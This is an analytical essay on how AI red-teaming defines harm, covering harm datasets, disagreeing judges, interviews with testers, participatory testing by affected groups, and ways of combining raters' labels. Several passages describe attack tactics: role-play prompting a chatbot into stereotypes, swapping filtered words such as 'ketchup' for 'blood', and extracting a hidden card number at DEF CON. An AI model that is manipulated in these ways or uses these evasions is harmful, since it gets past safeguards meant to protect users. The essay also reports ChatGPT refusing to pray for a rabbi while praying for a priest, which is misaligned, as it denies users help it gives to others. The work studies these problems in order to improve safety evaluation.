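HH-RLHF, the oldest of the four, barely defines harm. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to provoke Anthropic's models into bad behaviour and, at each turn, pick the more harmful of two replies. The researchers wanted to evaluate a training technique rather than prescribe what "harmless" means, so they mostly let workers interpret the word "as they see fit". This let workers object to things that no list had anticipated, but nobody can reconstruct afterwards which standard each worker applied. The task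 also steered them towards eliciting toxic language and help with crimes, such as planning a bank robbery.

AdvBench (2023) is a collection of harmful instructions and strings of text. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* summarises AdvBench's idea of harm as a violation of the model's alignment or safety constraints. This works for testing whether an attack gets past a model's training, but it is close to circular as a definition of harm because it leaves out any harm the developer never trained the model to avoid.

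*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists fourteen categories of harm, from hate speech and privacy violation to animal abuse. Annotators judged each question together with its answer, and the pair counted as safe only if it was "risk-neutral" in all fourteen categories. A harmful question could therefore be part of a safe pair if the answer was good. More than seventy crowdworkers labelled the data, all with a college-level education and good English. A quality-control department rechecked their work and kept in touch with the researchers to keep everyone aligned. In the larger version of the dataset, workers agreed about 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 61% of the time on which answer was less harmful, a disagreement that a majority vote would hide.

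*HarmBench* (2024) attempted to standardise adversarial testing, and its first release compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), HarmBench sorts harmful behaviours by the form of the request, such as whether it comes with a realistic story, and by its subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation. A trained classifier then determines whether the model complied with the request.

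HarmBench is much easier to repeat than HH-RLHF, but it gives raters much less room to object to something unexpected. All four datasets start from a user who requests or tries to provoke something bad. The woman with stomach pain asks for nothing improper, and she may still wait too long even though she is polite and the nurse is competent. BeaverTails has a category for discrimination and injustice that might cover her case, but its questions came from earlier collections of hostile prompts, which are unlikely to include a patient understating her pain.

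The lists of harms may come partly from social media. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that the categories in AI testing are strikingly similar to those that content moderators have long used, such as graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content and terrorism. Those categories suited companies that had to decide which posts to remove, but they may not suit a triage assistant, which helps decide who sees a doctor first.

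### Judges that disagree

Even a category of harm on the testers' list can go uncounted if the judge uses a different list. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

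To test how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 responses to eight judges used in this literature. The responses came from one attack on two older Llama models, and the first author also labelled them by hand. The hand labels showed the two models to be about equally vulnerable, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. HarmBench's classifier put them at 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes the second model look safer, though this gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes the second model look more dangerous.

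Misinformation explains much of this. The moderation tool has no category for it, and 23 of the 35 harmful responses it missed were answers to requests for misinformation. This real result resembles the invented numbers in the triage example. The tool also flagged many polite refusals because they mentioned bombs, which is an error rather than a different definition of harm. Most of the HarmBench classifier's errors involved fake news and fake reviews.

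Some of the variation came from the choice of threshold. One judge scored harm from 1 to 5. The success rate is 4.6% if a score of 3 or more counts as a success, and 1.3% if only a 5 counts. The pathologists faced the same kind of choice with ambiguous slides of rat livers. Testers often copy their threshold from an earlier paper without comment.

The hand labels also depended on value judgments. For requests about weapons or hacking, a response counted as harmful if the model offered any steps at all, even ones that would not work. Fake news counted only if it was plausible enough to do damage, which excluded obvious jokes. Someone who had been harmed by an absurd rumour, such as a candidate who lost an election because of it, might draw that line elsewhere. The annotator's knowledge mattered too, because a person who knows little about a country may accept an invented claim about its history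 as true. Wan and colleagues therefore offer these labels as one explicit reference point, not as the truth. They recommend that testers state their criterion, check the judge against a small hand-labelled sample, and report the labellers' expertise.

### The people who build the tests

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a paper from the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, helps explain why so many definitions of harm are second-hand. It draws on interviews with 22 people, of whom twelve had created test datasets and ten had reused existing ones. All had a background in computer science, and fifteen were PhD students. Only three worked in industry, so the study is better evidence about public datasets than about what companies do in private.

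Twenty of the 22 interviewees thought of testing as a search problem, in which a good method efficiently finds many different failures in an enormous set of possible prompts. Someone who thinks this way will naturally put effort into the search and take the definition of failure from elsewhere. Interviewees chose datasets because they were available, or because earlier papers had used them, which would make the results comparable.

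The study found that testers neglected where people would use the system and what they would want from it. They made many decisions about harm using their own judgment. One interviewee focused on illegal suggestions because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. Another, building a dataset about stigma, asked people about it and read the literature, but kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A third was working abroad and couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different at home.

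Nineteen of the 22 also tested only single exchanges, one prompt and one response, although people usually talk to chatbots for longer than that. The study cites an experiment in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English. Such tests can't reveal a chatbot that slowly makes a lonely teenager dependent on it, since each message may be harmless on its own.

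Finally, the testers neglected differences between users. The interviewers found that they often didn't specify whom a risk would affect, and assumed a generic population without considering children or old people in particular. They therefore had little reason to ask whether the people judging the responses belonged to the group at risk. None of the 22 interviewed had worked on adversarial testing with an expert from outside computer science, which some regretted. One said that scholars in the humanities and social sciences are more sensitive to certain ideas and would be natural collaborators.

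Generic tests are useful to researchers, as most of these interviewees were, because shared prompts let them compare attacks. A researcher who tries a new attack only on prompts about Spanish hospitals can't tell whether it beats last year's attack. The vendor, however, needs to know how its product treats patients. One interviewee, who did think about particular products, first asked what the application was, such as an insurance service or a customer agent, and then chose the data.

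### When the test threatens the launch

Testers inside companies face pressures that better datasets wouldn't remove. *Organization Matters* reports interviews with 17 people in China, including testers, engineers and product managers. More than half had less than a year's experience, and their situation may differ from that of testers elsewhere. But most of what they described comes from deadlines and hierarchy, which are not unique to China.

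Testing usually came late. Eleven interviewees said it started after developers had finished the software, and four said it happened just before release. By then, serious findings were hard to act on. Testers of a weather-prediction product discovered that they could pause the sensors linked to the AI system, a flaw in the architecture that the defending team could not fix. The leadership was furious and ordered the testers to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the testers should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Testers were often in a weak position to object, as on one government project where six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

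Where regulators set a minimum standard, companies tended to test only for that standard. An engineer for an online retailer said the company didn't want to be the least compliant in AI safety, so it aimed to be "the second least". One outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make a government chatbot reproduce them. Such a list is a kind of harm taxonomy, but officials and firms that monitor public opinion wrote it, and a chatbot could pass the test while giving its users terrible advice.

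Few of the testers used any research on users. When interviewers asked whom they were protecting, the testers gave vague answers such as teenagers, people who are easily taken in, or "only consumers". They might have learned from user research about effects that their tests missed. A survey at one company found that old people who had received false information from an AI system were unlikely to trust the technology again, an effect that the rate of harmful responses would not measure. Experts on a group can also miss problems that its members notice. At another company, which was building a therapy chatbot, psychologists had advised on the questionnaires and saw nothing wrong with them, but users found them confusing or annoying when a chatbot sent them.

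### What one can reasonably ask of it

Gillespie and colleagues think the central question is whose values determine what counts as harmful, and complain that AI companies seldom explain how they answer it. They draw a warning from social media, where platforms that began by relying on their own engineers and employees to judge content often underestimated the harms that women, racial minorities and people with stigmatised sexual identities faced. They make clear that their essay relies on this analogy and not on a study of testers, but the two sets of interviews suggest it is a good one.

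Gillespie and colleagues are also concerned about the testers, who may spend their days imagining what a harasser or a trafficker would type and then reading the result. Some suffer moral injury, which is distress at having acted against their own conscience. One company in the interviews in China gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom managers considered less likely to quit. Automated testing could spare people some of this work, but the researchers fear that it will also make the remaining human work easier to overlook.

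*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues from the research institute Data & Society, is more specific about where the method succeeds. It describes a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, where more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models. In one challenge, participants extracted a hidden credit card number more than a thousand times. Everyone can agree that revealing the number is a fault, but people agree less about whether a response is fair, and the brief concludes that adversarial testing is a poor way to assess fairness. The organisers had also fixed all 21 challenges in advance, so participants had no chance to discover a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

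Defenders of adversarial testing can accept nearly all of this and still argue that it is unfair to blame the method for missing problems it wasn't designed to find. Computer security teams adopted it to find particular weaknesses, and it does that well. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, even if the success rate is low and the prompts are unrepresentative, and the developer can often fix it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* calls the method a small part of a more complete set of tools, and Friedler and colleagues want companies to combine it with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation.

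This is a good defence of the method, but not of a common way of using it. An incomplete taxonomy matters little if a vendor only tells a hospital that its testers found and fixed twenty faults. But a vendor that calls the assistant safe because only 1% of attacks succeeded is assuming that the taxonomy is complete. The toolkit in *Securing the AI Agent* produces an overall safety score along with detailed records, and a busy hospital manager will probably read only the score.

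Combining methods also helps only if they come in the right order. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, which argues for public participation in testing, notes that in-house testing tends to favour developers' harm categories over those users might articulate. Consultation can correct this if it happens before the vendor settles its list of harms. Ten conversations with older patients might be enough to learn that some of them call severe pain "a bit of discomfort", and the testers could then write their fifty pairs of cases in a day or two. If the vendor holds the same conversations after launch, it will have a test report with a low success rate and a separate file of complaints that the rate doesn't reflect.

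## Adversarial testing done by the people affected

The triage vendor could go further than consulting older patients and let them write the prompts and judge the responses. People who favour this usually claim both that those who live with a problem are better at making a system fail and that they are better at noticing when it has failed. There is more evidence for the second claim than for the first.

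### Attacking and judging

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested the two claims separately. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a company's language model and tried to make it break a rule. Software wrote their instructions by combining a rule, a type of use and a level of hostility. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also included a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Half of the attacks on each group came from its own members. Members also did most of the rating, and the researchers had outsiders rate some conversations for comparison.

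Members thought the model had definitely or probably broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of the conversations they rated, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (For the two rules together, the paper's text gives 45% and 30%, but its table gives 45% and 39%.) Most conversations had raters from only one group, so the differences may partly reflect which conversations each group rated. But the raters' comments help explain the gap. Members more often objected to allusions and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders were more willing to give the model credit for a refusal or a disclaimer.

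Members of a group were not significantly better than outsiders at making the model fail. Belonging to a group seems to change what people recognise as hatred of it without making them better at attacking the model. However, this result only measures how often attacks succeeded, and outsiders may succeed just as often with less realistic attacks.

### Twenty graduates of regional universities

South Koreans who attend regional universities, derogatorily called *jibangdae*, are often assumed to be less able than students in Seoul, and they can face this prejudice in job interviews and on blind dates. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to get chatbots, in most cases ChatGPT, to express the prejudice. They advertised on two Korean online forums, and 117 people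 expressed interest. Applicants had to describe how the stereotype had upset them and complete a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. The researchers turned away seven who reported signs such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and told them where to find counselling.

Each participant had 20 minutes of training, 45 minutes to attack the chatbot, a short guided meditation and a long interview, and earned $38. They made 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful. They started from templates but added details from their own experience. One participant, who worked as a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted tutors from prestigious universities. He had the chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then mocks the tutor to a friend. Giving the chatbot a prejudiced character to play worked in 26 of 37 attempts, and urging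 it to be more aggressive worked in all nine.

Participants objected to some replies that were much milder than abuse. The chatbots often described discrimination as a fact of life, and some replies advised graduates to overcome it by their own efforts. A filter that looks for insults would probably miss these replies. But participants also discounted their own reactions. Many thought a good tester should be objective, so they classed a hurtful reply as safe when it rested on statistics. Affected people who are asked to judge a system may therefore apply the standard they imagine an expert would use, instead of giving their own view. The patient who calls severe pain "a bit of discomfort" might likewise rate the triage assistant generously.

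Participants filled in psychological questionnaires just before and after the attacks. The effect size *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

| Measure | After the session | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Higher | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative feelings | Higher | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Higher | 0.71 | 0.005 |
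| Regard for own group | Lower | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | | 0.241 |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | | 0.708 |

The fall in regard for one's own group is barely significant and would not remain so after correcting for the six measures tested. The rise in distress is hard to dismiss, but the study had no control group, and most people would probably feel worse after spending 45 minutes getting a chatbot to produce abuse, whoever the abuse was about. The researchers did not follow up with the participants, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. One explained that the chatbot had learned from society at large, so when it speaks "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

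These figures probably understate how much the task would affect regional graduates in general, because the researchers excluded those most at risk. They were right to do so, but this also left out of the test some of the people whom the stereotype may have hurt most.

The evidence of benefits comes from the interviews. Fourteen participants wanted more time, and most were willing to do it again. They took pride in a successful attack and were surprised at how easily they could get a chatbot to respond badly. Some of this may be politeness, since the interviewers had designed the exercise. But one participant, whose attacks all failed, felt ashamed of having tried to make ChatGPT say that regional students were inferior. Kim and colleagues suggest counting a good reply as an achievement too, so that success doesn't depend on getting an insulting one.

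One participant compared the work to a developer's trade and thought that someone who had never faced the stereotype couldn't ask the deeper questions. The participant may be right, but no outsiders took part, so the study couldn't test this. The result in *STAR* is a reason to doubt that outsiders would have failed more often.

### Harms missing from the form

Affected people can also report harms that test designers haven't thought of. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Over twelve weeks, more than 500 students typed prompts into a website that showed pictures from seven image models, and submitted 26,139 that they considered harmful. The form they used listed four kinds of harm (stereotypes, violence, sexual content and hate) and had a box marked "Other".

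Students who chose "Other" described harms in their comments that the usual frameworks don't cover. Many were violations of religious or local norms, such as a Sikh man smoking at the Golden Temple, visitors wearing sandals in a temple, Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, which is taboo in their part of Ghana, or a man waving with his left hand. In others, the model had erased something, as when a request for a surgeon from the Ewe, a West African people, produced a white man operating on a sheep. Students in Kano hardly ever left such comments, so this part of the analysis leaves out Nigeria.

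Google's image classifier ShieldGemma 2 did not flag 55.5% of the submitted pictures, partly because it checks only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content. But it also did not flag 49% of the pictures that students had labelled as violent, so the difference in categories doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

It is not obvious how developers should respond to these reports, and Rastogi and colleagues leave the question open. Students in Punjab objected to pictures of black cats crossing a road, and someone flagged a picture of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. Many Christians and Muslims there might like that picture, so blocking it would favor some of the people affected over others.

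This work was also hard on the testers. Only the Punjab site had money for a counsellor, and about 39% of the students there used the service.

In *Red teaming with faith leaders*, Lutz and Weyl (2026) ran a smaller exercise on text, in which 11 Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders from the Seattle area spent a day at Microsoft Research testing ChatGPT with 738 prompts. The organisers suggested sorting users into benign and malicious. The leaders found this too crude, since many of the people they worried about were sincere and in trouble. ChatGPT offered to pray for a priest but refused to pray for a rabbi on the same team. It also continued conversations when the leaders thought it should have referred the person to a human.

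Lutz and Weyl then gave 671 prompts based on the workshop to an older model, GPT-4o, and ran the results through Microsoft's standard scorers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Only 13% scored above zero. The exchanges that scored zero included one with a user who could hear Jesus's voice and had heard others call it mental illness, and one with a user who planned to max out credit cards before the rapture. Using four scorers they wrote based on the leaders' concerns, the researchers found that 47% of responses acknowledged the user's faith and 23% pointed to any human help. Lutz checked these scorers on a sample of 120 scores, but the leaders did not check them.

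A separate test, *FaithfulBench* (2026), supports part of the leaders' complaint. It covers eight religious traditions and five models, and describes a "secular therapeutic default" in which models present religious rulings as options and treat guilt as something to dissolve. When the user stated their faith in one line, the score for Sunni Islam rose by half a point on a scale from −1 to +1, so part of the problem is that the model hasn't been told the user's faith. However, the scores measure agreement with the tradition's own answer, and a believer may want a different answer from a chatbot.

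### Multiplying the tests

Tests that people write by hand are slow to collect. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tried to multiply them with Seed2Harvest. They took 1,000 innocent-looking prompts that had produced harmful pictures in Adversarial Nibbler, an open online challenge. From the testers' notes they identified seven strategies, such as changing the place, or asking for ketchup where a filter would block "blood". For each prompt and strategy, four language models wrote five variants each, and an algorithm kept four of the 20, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, which makes 28 variants per prompt. After some refusals, they had 27,650 variants in about twelve hours of computing.

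The original prompts named 58 places and the new ones named 535. Since a long list can still be mostly about a few places, Quaye and colleagues also calculated the Shannon entropy

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of all mentions that go to place *i*. It rose from 5.28 to 7.48, which is equivalent to going from 39 equally common places to about 180. In a later version tested on three datasets, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Scale Gap*, report that coverage of places and population groups grew about twentyfold on average.

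The new prompts were not consistently better at producing harmful pictures. In the 2025 experiment, a nudity detector flagged 31% of the pictures from the new prompts, compared with 41% from the original prompts, and a broader classifier flagged 12%, compared with 18%. A third filter flagged more of the pictures from the new prompts, 36% compared with 15%.

More importantly, mentioning Cape Coast in a prompt doesn't give anyone there a say. Classifiers checked all the new pictures, and they would presumably not flag a man waving with his left hand. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that the method may repeat the biases of a narrow set of starting prompts. It would still be useful to the triage vendor, provided that a patient who plays down her pain had written some of the starting cases. It could turn fifty pairs of cases written by patients into 1,400 overnight, with different symptoms and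 wording.

### Who turns up

Opening adversarial testing to the public doesn't bring in everyone affected. The public exercise at DEF CON in 2023 drew a much wider crowd than a company's own staff. Visitors could use a laptop for fifty minutes, and the organisers had also invited community-college students and groups such as Black Tech Street, from Tulsa. When Weidinger and colleagues sorted about 3,900 of the resulting conversations by topic, roughly 43% were about AI training and refusals, account passwords, or personal or financial data. About 7% were about racism, other hatred of particular groups, or race or gender bias. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones, but DEF CON is weak evidence for this because participants may have just followed its preset challenges.

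The same sorting included about 3,200 real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30% of these were about advice and recommendations, compared with 16 of the DEF CON conversations and 52 of a similar number from *STAR*. People who set out to attack a model evidently look for different faults from the ones that annoy them in ordinary use. Ordinary bad advice would affect the woman with stomach pain, but people competing to extract passwords wouldn't find it.

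Open contests can also depend heavily on one participant. Rastogi and colleagues compared their students' prompts with those from the online challenge Adversarial Nibbler. They found that a large group of the online prompts had little in common with the students', and that one person had submitted most of that group. The locally recruited students included a culturally specific reference in 58% of their prompts, compared with 74% online, but their references were more varied, with less about art and more about food, ritual and social life.

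The students were not typical of their regions either. They were younger and better educated than their neighbours, and probably knew more Western media. Eight of the 11 faith leaders were men, and all 11 had used ChatGPT or something like it. Leaders also have their own interests. An imam or a rabbi has good reasons to want a chatbot to send troubled people to clergy, but a gay teenager who is afraid of the congregation may be asking a chatbot because it isn't clergy. The leaders knew that people turn to AI because it seems not to judge them, but they still hoped it would guide such people back to a religious community or to spiritually competent mental-health care.

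Better recruitment could fix much of this. To test the assistant, a hospital could pay patients who rarely complain, and visit those who can't travel.

### Who sets the question and who acts on the answer

Better recruitment would not give testers control over the task. In *STAR*, the rules came from a company's safety policy. In *PLACES*, lecturers validated the students' submissions, and the research team circulated examples of prompts to imitate and to avoid. Another limit is that communities can report problems, but developers decide what to do about them. Lutz and Weyl call this the "participatory ceiling", a phrase they take from Harini Suresh and colleagues. They say their own method only partly overcomes it. The studies of the Korean graduates, the students and the faith leaders describe what the testers found, but they don't describe any change a developer made as a result.

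Outsiders have more freedom when they re-examine a system on their own initiative. Since 2016, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a tool that scores reports of possible neglect from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues (2023), from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, re-analysed the tool in *The Devil is in the Details*, using data the county supplied. They asked questions a parent might ask, such as why one child's high score should mark the whole household, and whether a family can ever leave its past behind. Parents cannot change some of the tool's inputs, such as whether a person has ever been in the county jail or used certain public mental-health services.

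These researchers were statisticians and advocates rather than parents. Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining New Futures beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, held workshops with 35 people who had been through the child-welfare system or worked in it. Some participants proposed alternatives that used little or no technology. An adversarial test could not have produced those proposals, because testers look for faults in a tool that somebody has already decided to use.

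In Chicago, the Invisible Institute, a journalism nonprofit, re-examined complaints against the police from 2011 to 2015. The city had filed them under its own categories, so a complaint about sexual misconduct during a search could be filed as a complaint about a search. About 200 volunteers read and labelled complaints using the project's own categories, and the journalist Trina Reynolds-Tyler used their labels to train a classifier that searched thousands more. It found 54 complaints about how the police had handled missing-person cases. These contributed to the series *Missing in Chicago* (2023), which won a Pulitzer Prize. The project, rather than the police, chose what to look for in the complaints, but the police department still decided whether to change how it looked for missing people.

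Both projects depended on obtaining official records. Lutz and Weyl point out that their audit cost less than $30 and needed nobody's invitation, but that works only for a model the public can use, such as ChatGPT. Only hospital staff can open the triage assistant, so a patients' group could test it only if the hospital or the vendor gave it access, and they would then decide what the group could see and publish.

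## How individual judgments of harm are combined into one label

Suppose the hospital does give a patients' group access, and its members judge the assistant's responses. They will sometimes disagree with the vendor's other raters and with one another, but the vendor will probably still want to label each response either harmful or safe. Combining the judgments into one label can hide a concern that many patients share.

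Adversarial tests and safeguards both depend on such labels, because the classifiers they use often learn from labelled examples. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that developers typically settle disagreements between raters by majority vote. Using language models as raters doesn't remove the disagreement. When Oesterling and colleagues had five older models label the same responses about drugs and weapons, any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses.

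### One statement and a hundred raters

In a hypothetical case, the assistant tells a nurse that older patients tend to exaggerate their pain. The vendor asks 100 people, 12 of them over 65, whether this statement is harmful. Nine of the 12 older raters (75%) say yes, as do 22 of the other 88 (25%). Overall, 31% call the statement harmful, so a majority vote labels it safe even though most of the older raters disagree. Giving the two groups equal weight would raise the share calling it harmful to 50%.

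If the older raters' answers get a weight of *w* and everyone else's get 1 − *w*, the combined percentage is

75*w* + 25(1 − *w*) = 25 + 50*w*

A simple count sets *w* at 0.12, because 12 of the 100 raters happened to be over 65. Nobody at the vendor chose that weight for older people's views. Even if all 12 had objected, the total objecting would have been only 34%. For a majority, they would have needed 39 of the other 88 raters to agree with them.

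Real gaps are often smaller, such as the nine-point gap between targeted groups and outsiders on hate speech in *STAR*. With a gap of that size, reweighting changes the label only when the raters are almost evenly split.

Few projects can afford 100 raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) put the usual number at three to five in *DICES Dataset*. With so few raters, the label would depend partly on whom the vendor picked. If it picked five of these 100 people at random, there would be a 52% chance that none was over 65 and a 17% chance that most of the five would call the statement harmful.

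### Other ways to count

One alternative is to keep the full distribution, so that the label becomes "31% harmful, 69% safe". A developer can then train a model to predict the percentages and measure its error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic dialects, mentions the Manhattan distance, which adds up the sizes of the errors. A model that predicted 40% harmful and 60% safe would be off by 9 + 9 = 18 points. But the distribution doesn't show who objected. The total would also be 31% if 4 of the 12 older raters and 27 of the others had objected, and then age would have made almost no difference. A safeguard also has to block the statement or let it through, so somebody still has to choose a threshold.

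Reporting results by group shows which groups objected, but it takes more raters. With only 12 raters over 65, the 95% confidence interval around the 75% who objected runs from about 47% to 91%.

A third method is to choose a jury and state its composition. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used about 107,000 social media comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) by five people from a pool of 17,280 Americans. The researchers trained a model to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment. The user specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages. Users can give more seats to women when a comment is about women, and ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse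 the verdict.

In the triage example, these rules give different results:

| Rule | Share who call it harmful | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 100 raters | 31% | Safe |
| Equal weight for each group | 50% | Tie |
| Harmful if most of either group objects | 75% and 25% | Harmful |
| Jury with 7 of 12 seats for people over 65 | 54% on average | Harmful |
| Full distribution | 31% | None until someone sets a threshold |

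Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and could use 16 of the designs. On average, these juries reversed 14% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that people disagreed about more.

However, the software only predicts how jurors would rate a comment, without showing it to them. Its predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.61 points, on a scale where one point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic". Errors partly cancel out within a jury, and the average error for groups of ten was 0.27. This may be accurate enough for a filter that handles millions of messages, but a vendor with fifty pairs of cases would do better to ask twelve patients directly.

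### DICES and the lenient majority

Aroyo and colleagues built DICES, mainly at Google in 2023, as an early large-scale attempt to record disagreement about chatbots. In its more intensive half, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

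In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. Individual members of the diverse crowd may well have found more harms than the experts did, but the majority vote would have labelled a conversation safe if only a third of them noticed a harm in it.

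Oesterling and colleagues later used the DICES ratings to infer the rules that different groups seemed to apply. Most groups had rules that picked out responses they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials objected to this reply more than older raters did. In another, college graduates objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, which looked like medical advice, while raters with less education thought it was fine. So a majority vote can also override people who are not especially vulnerable.

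### Whose toxicity gets removed

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, studied how such votes affect the people who read the comments that remain. They used the same collection of comments as Gordon and colleagues, and analysed about 500,000 ratings that 16,221 people gave to 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person had rated how toxic a comment was and had also said that it should be allowed, that it should be removed, or that the decision depended on the context.

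Chen and Lee first compared how different people judged the same comments. The estimated probability of wanting a comment removed was 33% for women and 30% for men. It was 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. It was 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 31% for everyone else.

These differences are small, but they can add up. Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from the respondents. For each comment that at least one team member had rated, they randomly picked one member who had rated it and used that person's recorded answer to decide whether the comment stayed. They ran the simulation 2,000 times for each mix of moderators. Then they used each group's own ratings to calculate how much less toxic the remaining comments were. For instance, if women's average toxicity rating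 fell from 1.0 to 0.8, moderation would have reduced toxicity for women by 20%.

As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team that matched the US population reduced toxicity by 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. A team that matched surveys of Reddit's mostly male moderators reduced it by 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men.

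Representative teams didn't protect everyone equally. In all four realistic teams that Chen and Lee simulated, LGB respondents got a reduction of 9% to 11%, while other respondents got 14% to 18%. LGB people had to make up about 40% of the team before the two groups were equally protected, and about 70% when a majority of five moderators decided each comment. Under that majority rule, Black respondents were less protected than white respondents until about 60% of the moderators were Black.

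Black respondents fared badly even though they wanted more comments removed than white respondents did. A group's protection depends on whether moderators remove the particular comments that the group finds toxic, and other moderators removed plenty of comments but left up many of those that Black respondents rated worst. Chen and Lee suggest that people more readily notice harms that resemble their own group's experience. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

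The simulation has some weaknesses. Each comment had only about five ratings, so a small group's opinion of a comment could come from one person, who might also be the simulated moderator. This would exaggerate how much moderators protect their own group. The pattern held when panels of three to twenty decided, but Chen and Lee had to use a model to estimate most of the panels' judgments. The respondents were American crowdworkers, and the sample over-represented comments that people argue about. The measure also counts only what moderation removes, so deleting every comment would count as perfect protection for everyone.

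### Does keeping disagreement make a model safer?

Preserving minority views might also make models better by other people's standards. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness.

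Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. In the paper's summary, this result is worded as men rating responses 18% less toxic than women did, but the figure is an odds ratio, not a difference in average ratings. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than white participants'.

The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven small open models to prefer less toxic answers. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 1.

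| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, about 53% more than the 0.158 reduction from majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that including more views makes models safer.

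The result is encouraging, but the data put majority voting at a disadvantage. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale. Three people will often pick three different points, and the researchers broke ties at random, so it isn't surprising that majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. Keeping every rating also provided more training examples, while requiring agreement left very few, because raters differed at least slightly on 85% of the answers.

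The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also produced one rating per answer and did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Averaging preserves strong objections better than voting does. If two people choose 3 for toxicity and one chooses 5, the majority rating is 3 but the average rounds to 4. This is a good reason to ask how strongly people object, but it doesn't show that the dissenters would prefer the resulting model, because GPT-4o-mini judged the outcome instead of them.

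### Mistakes and real differences

Some of this disagreement is error. The DICES researchers excluded 15% of their raters, and they acknowledge that they still can't reliably tell sincere disagreement from carelessness or a badly designed task.

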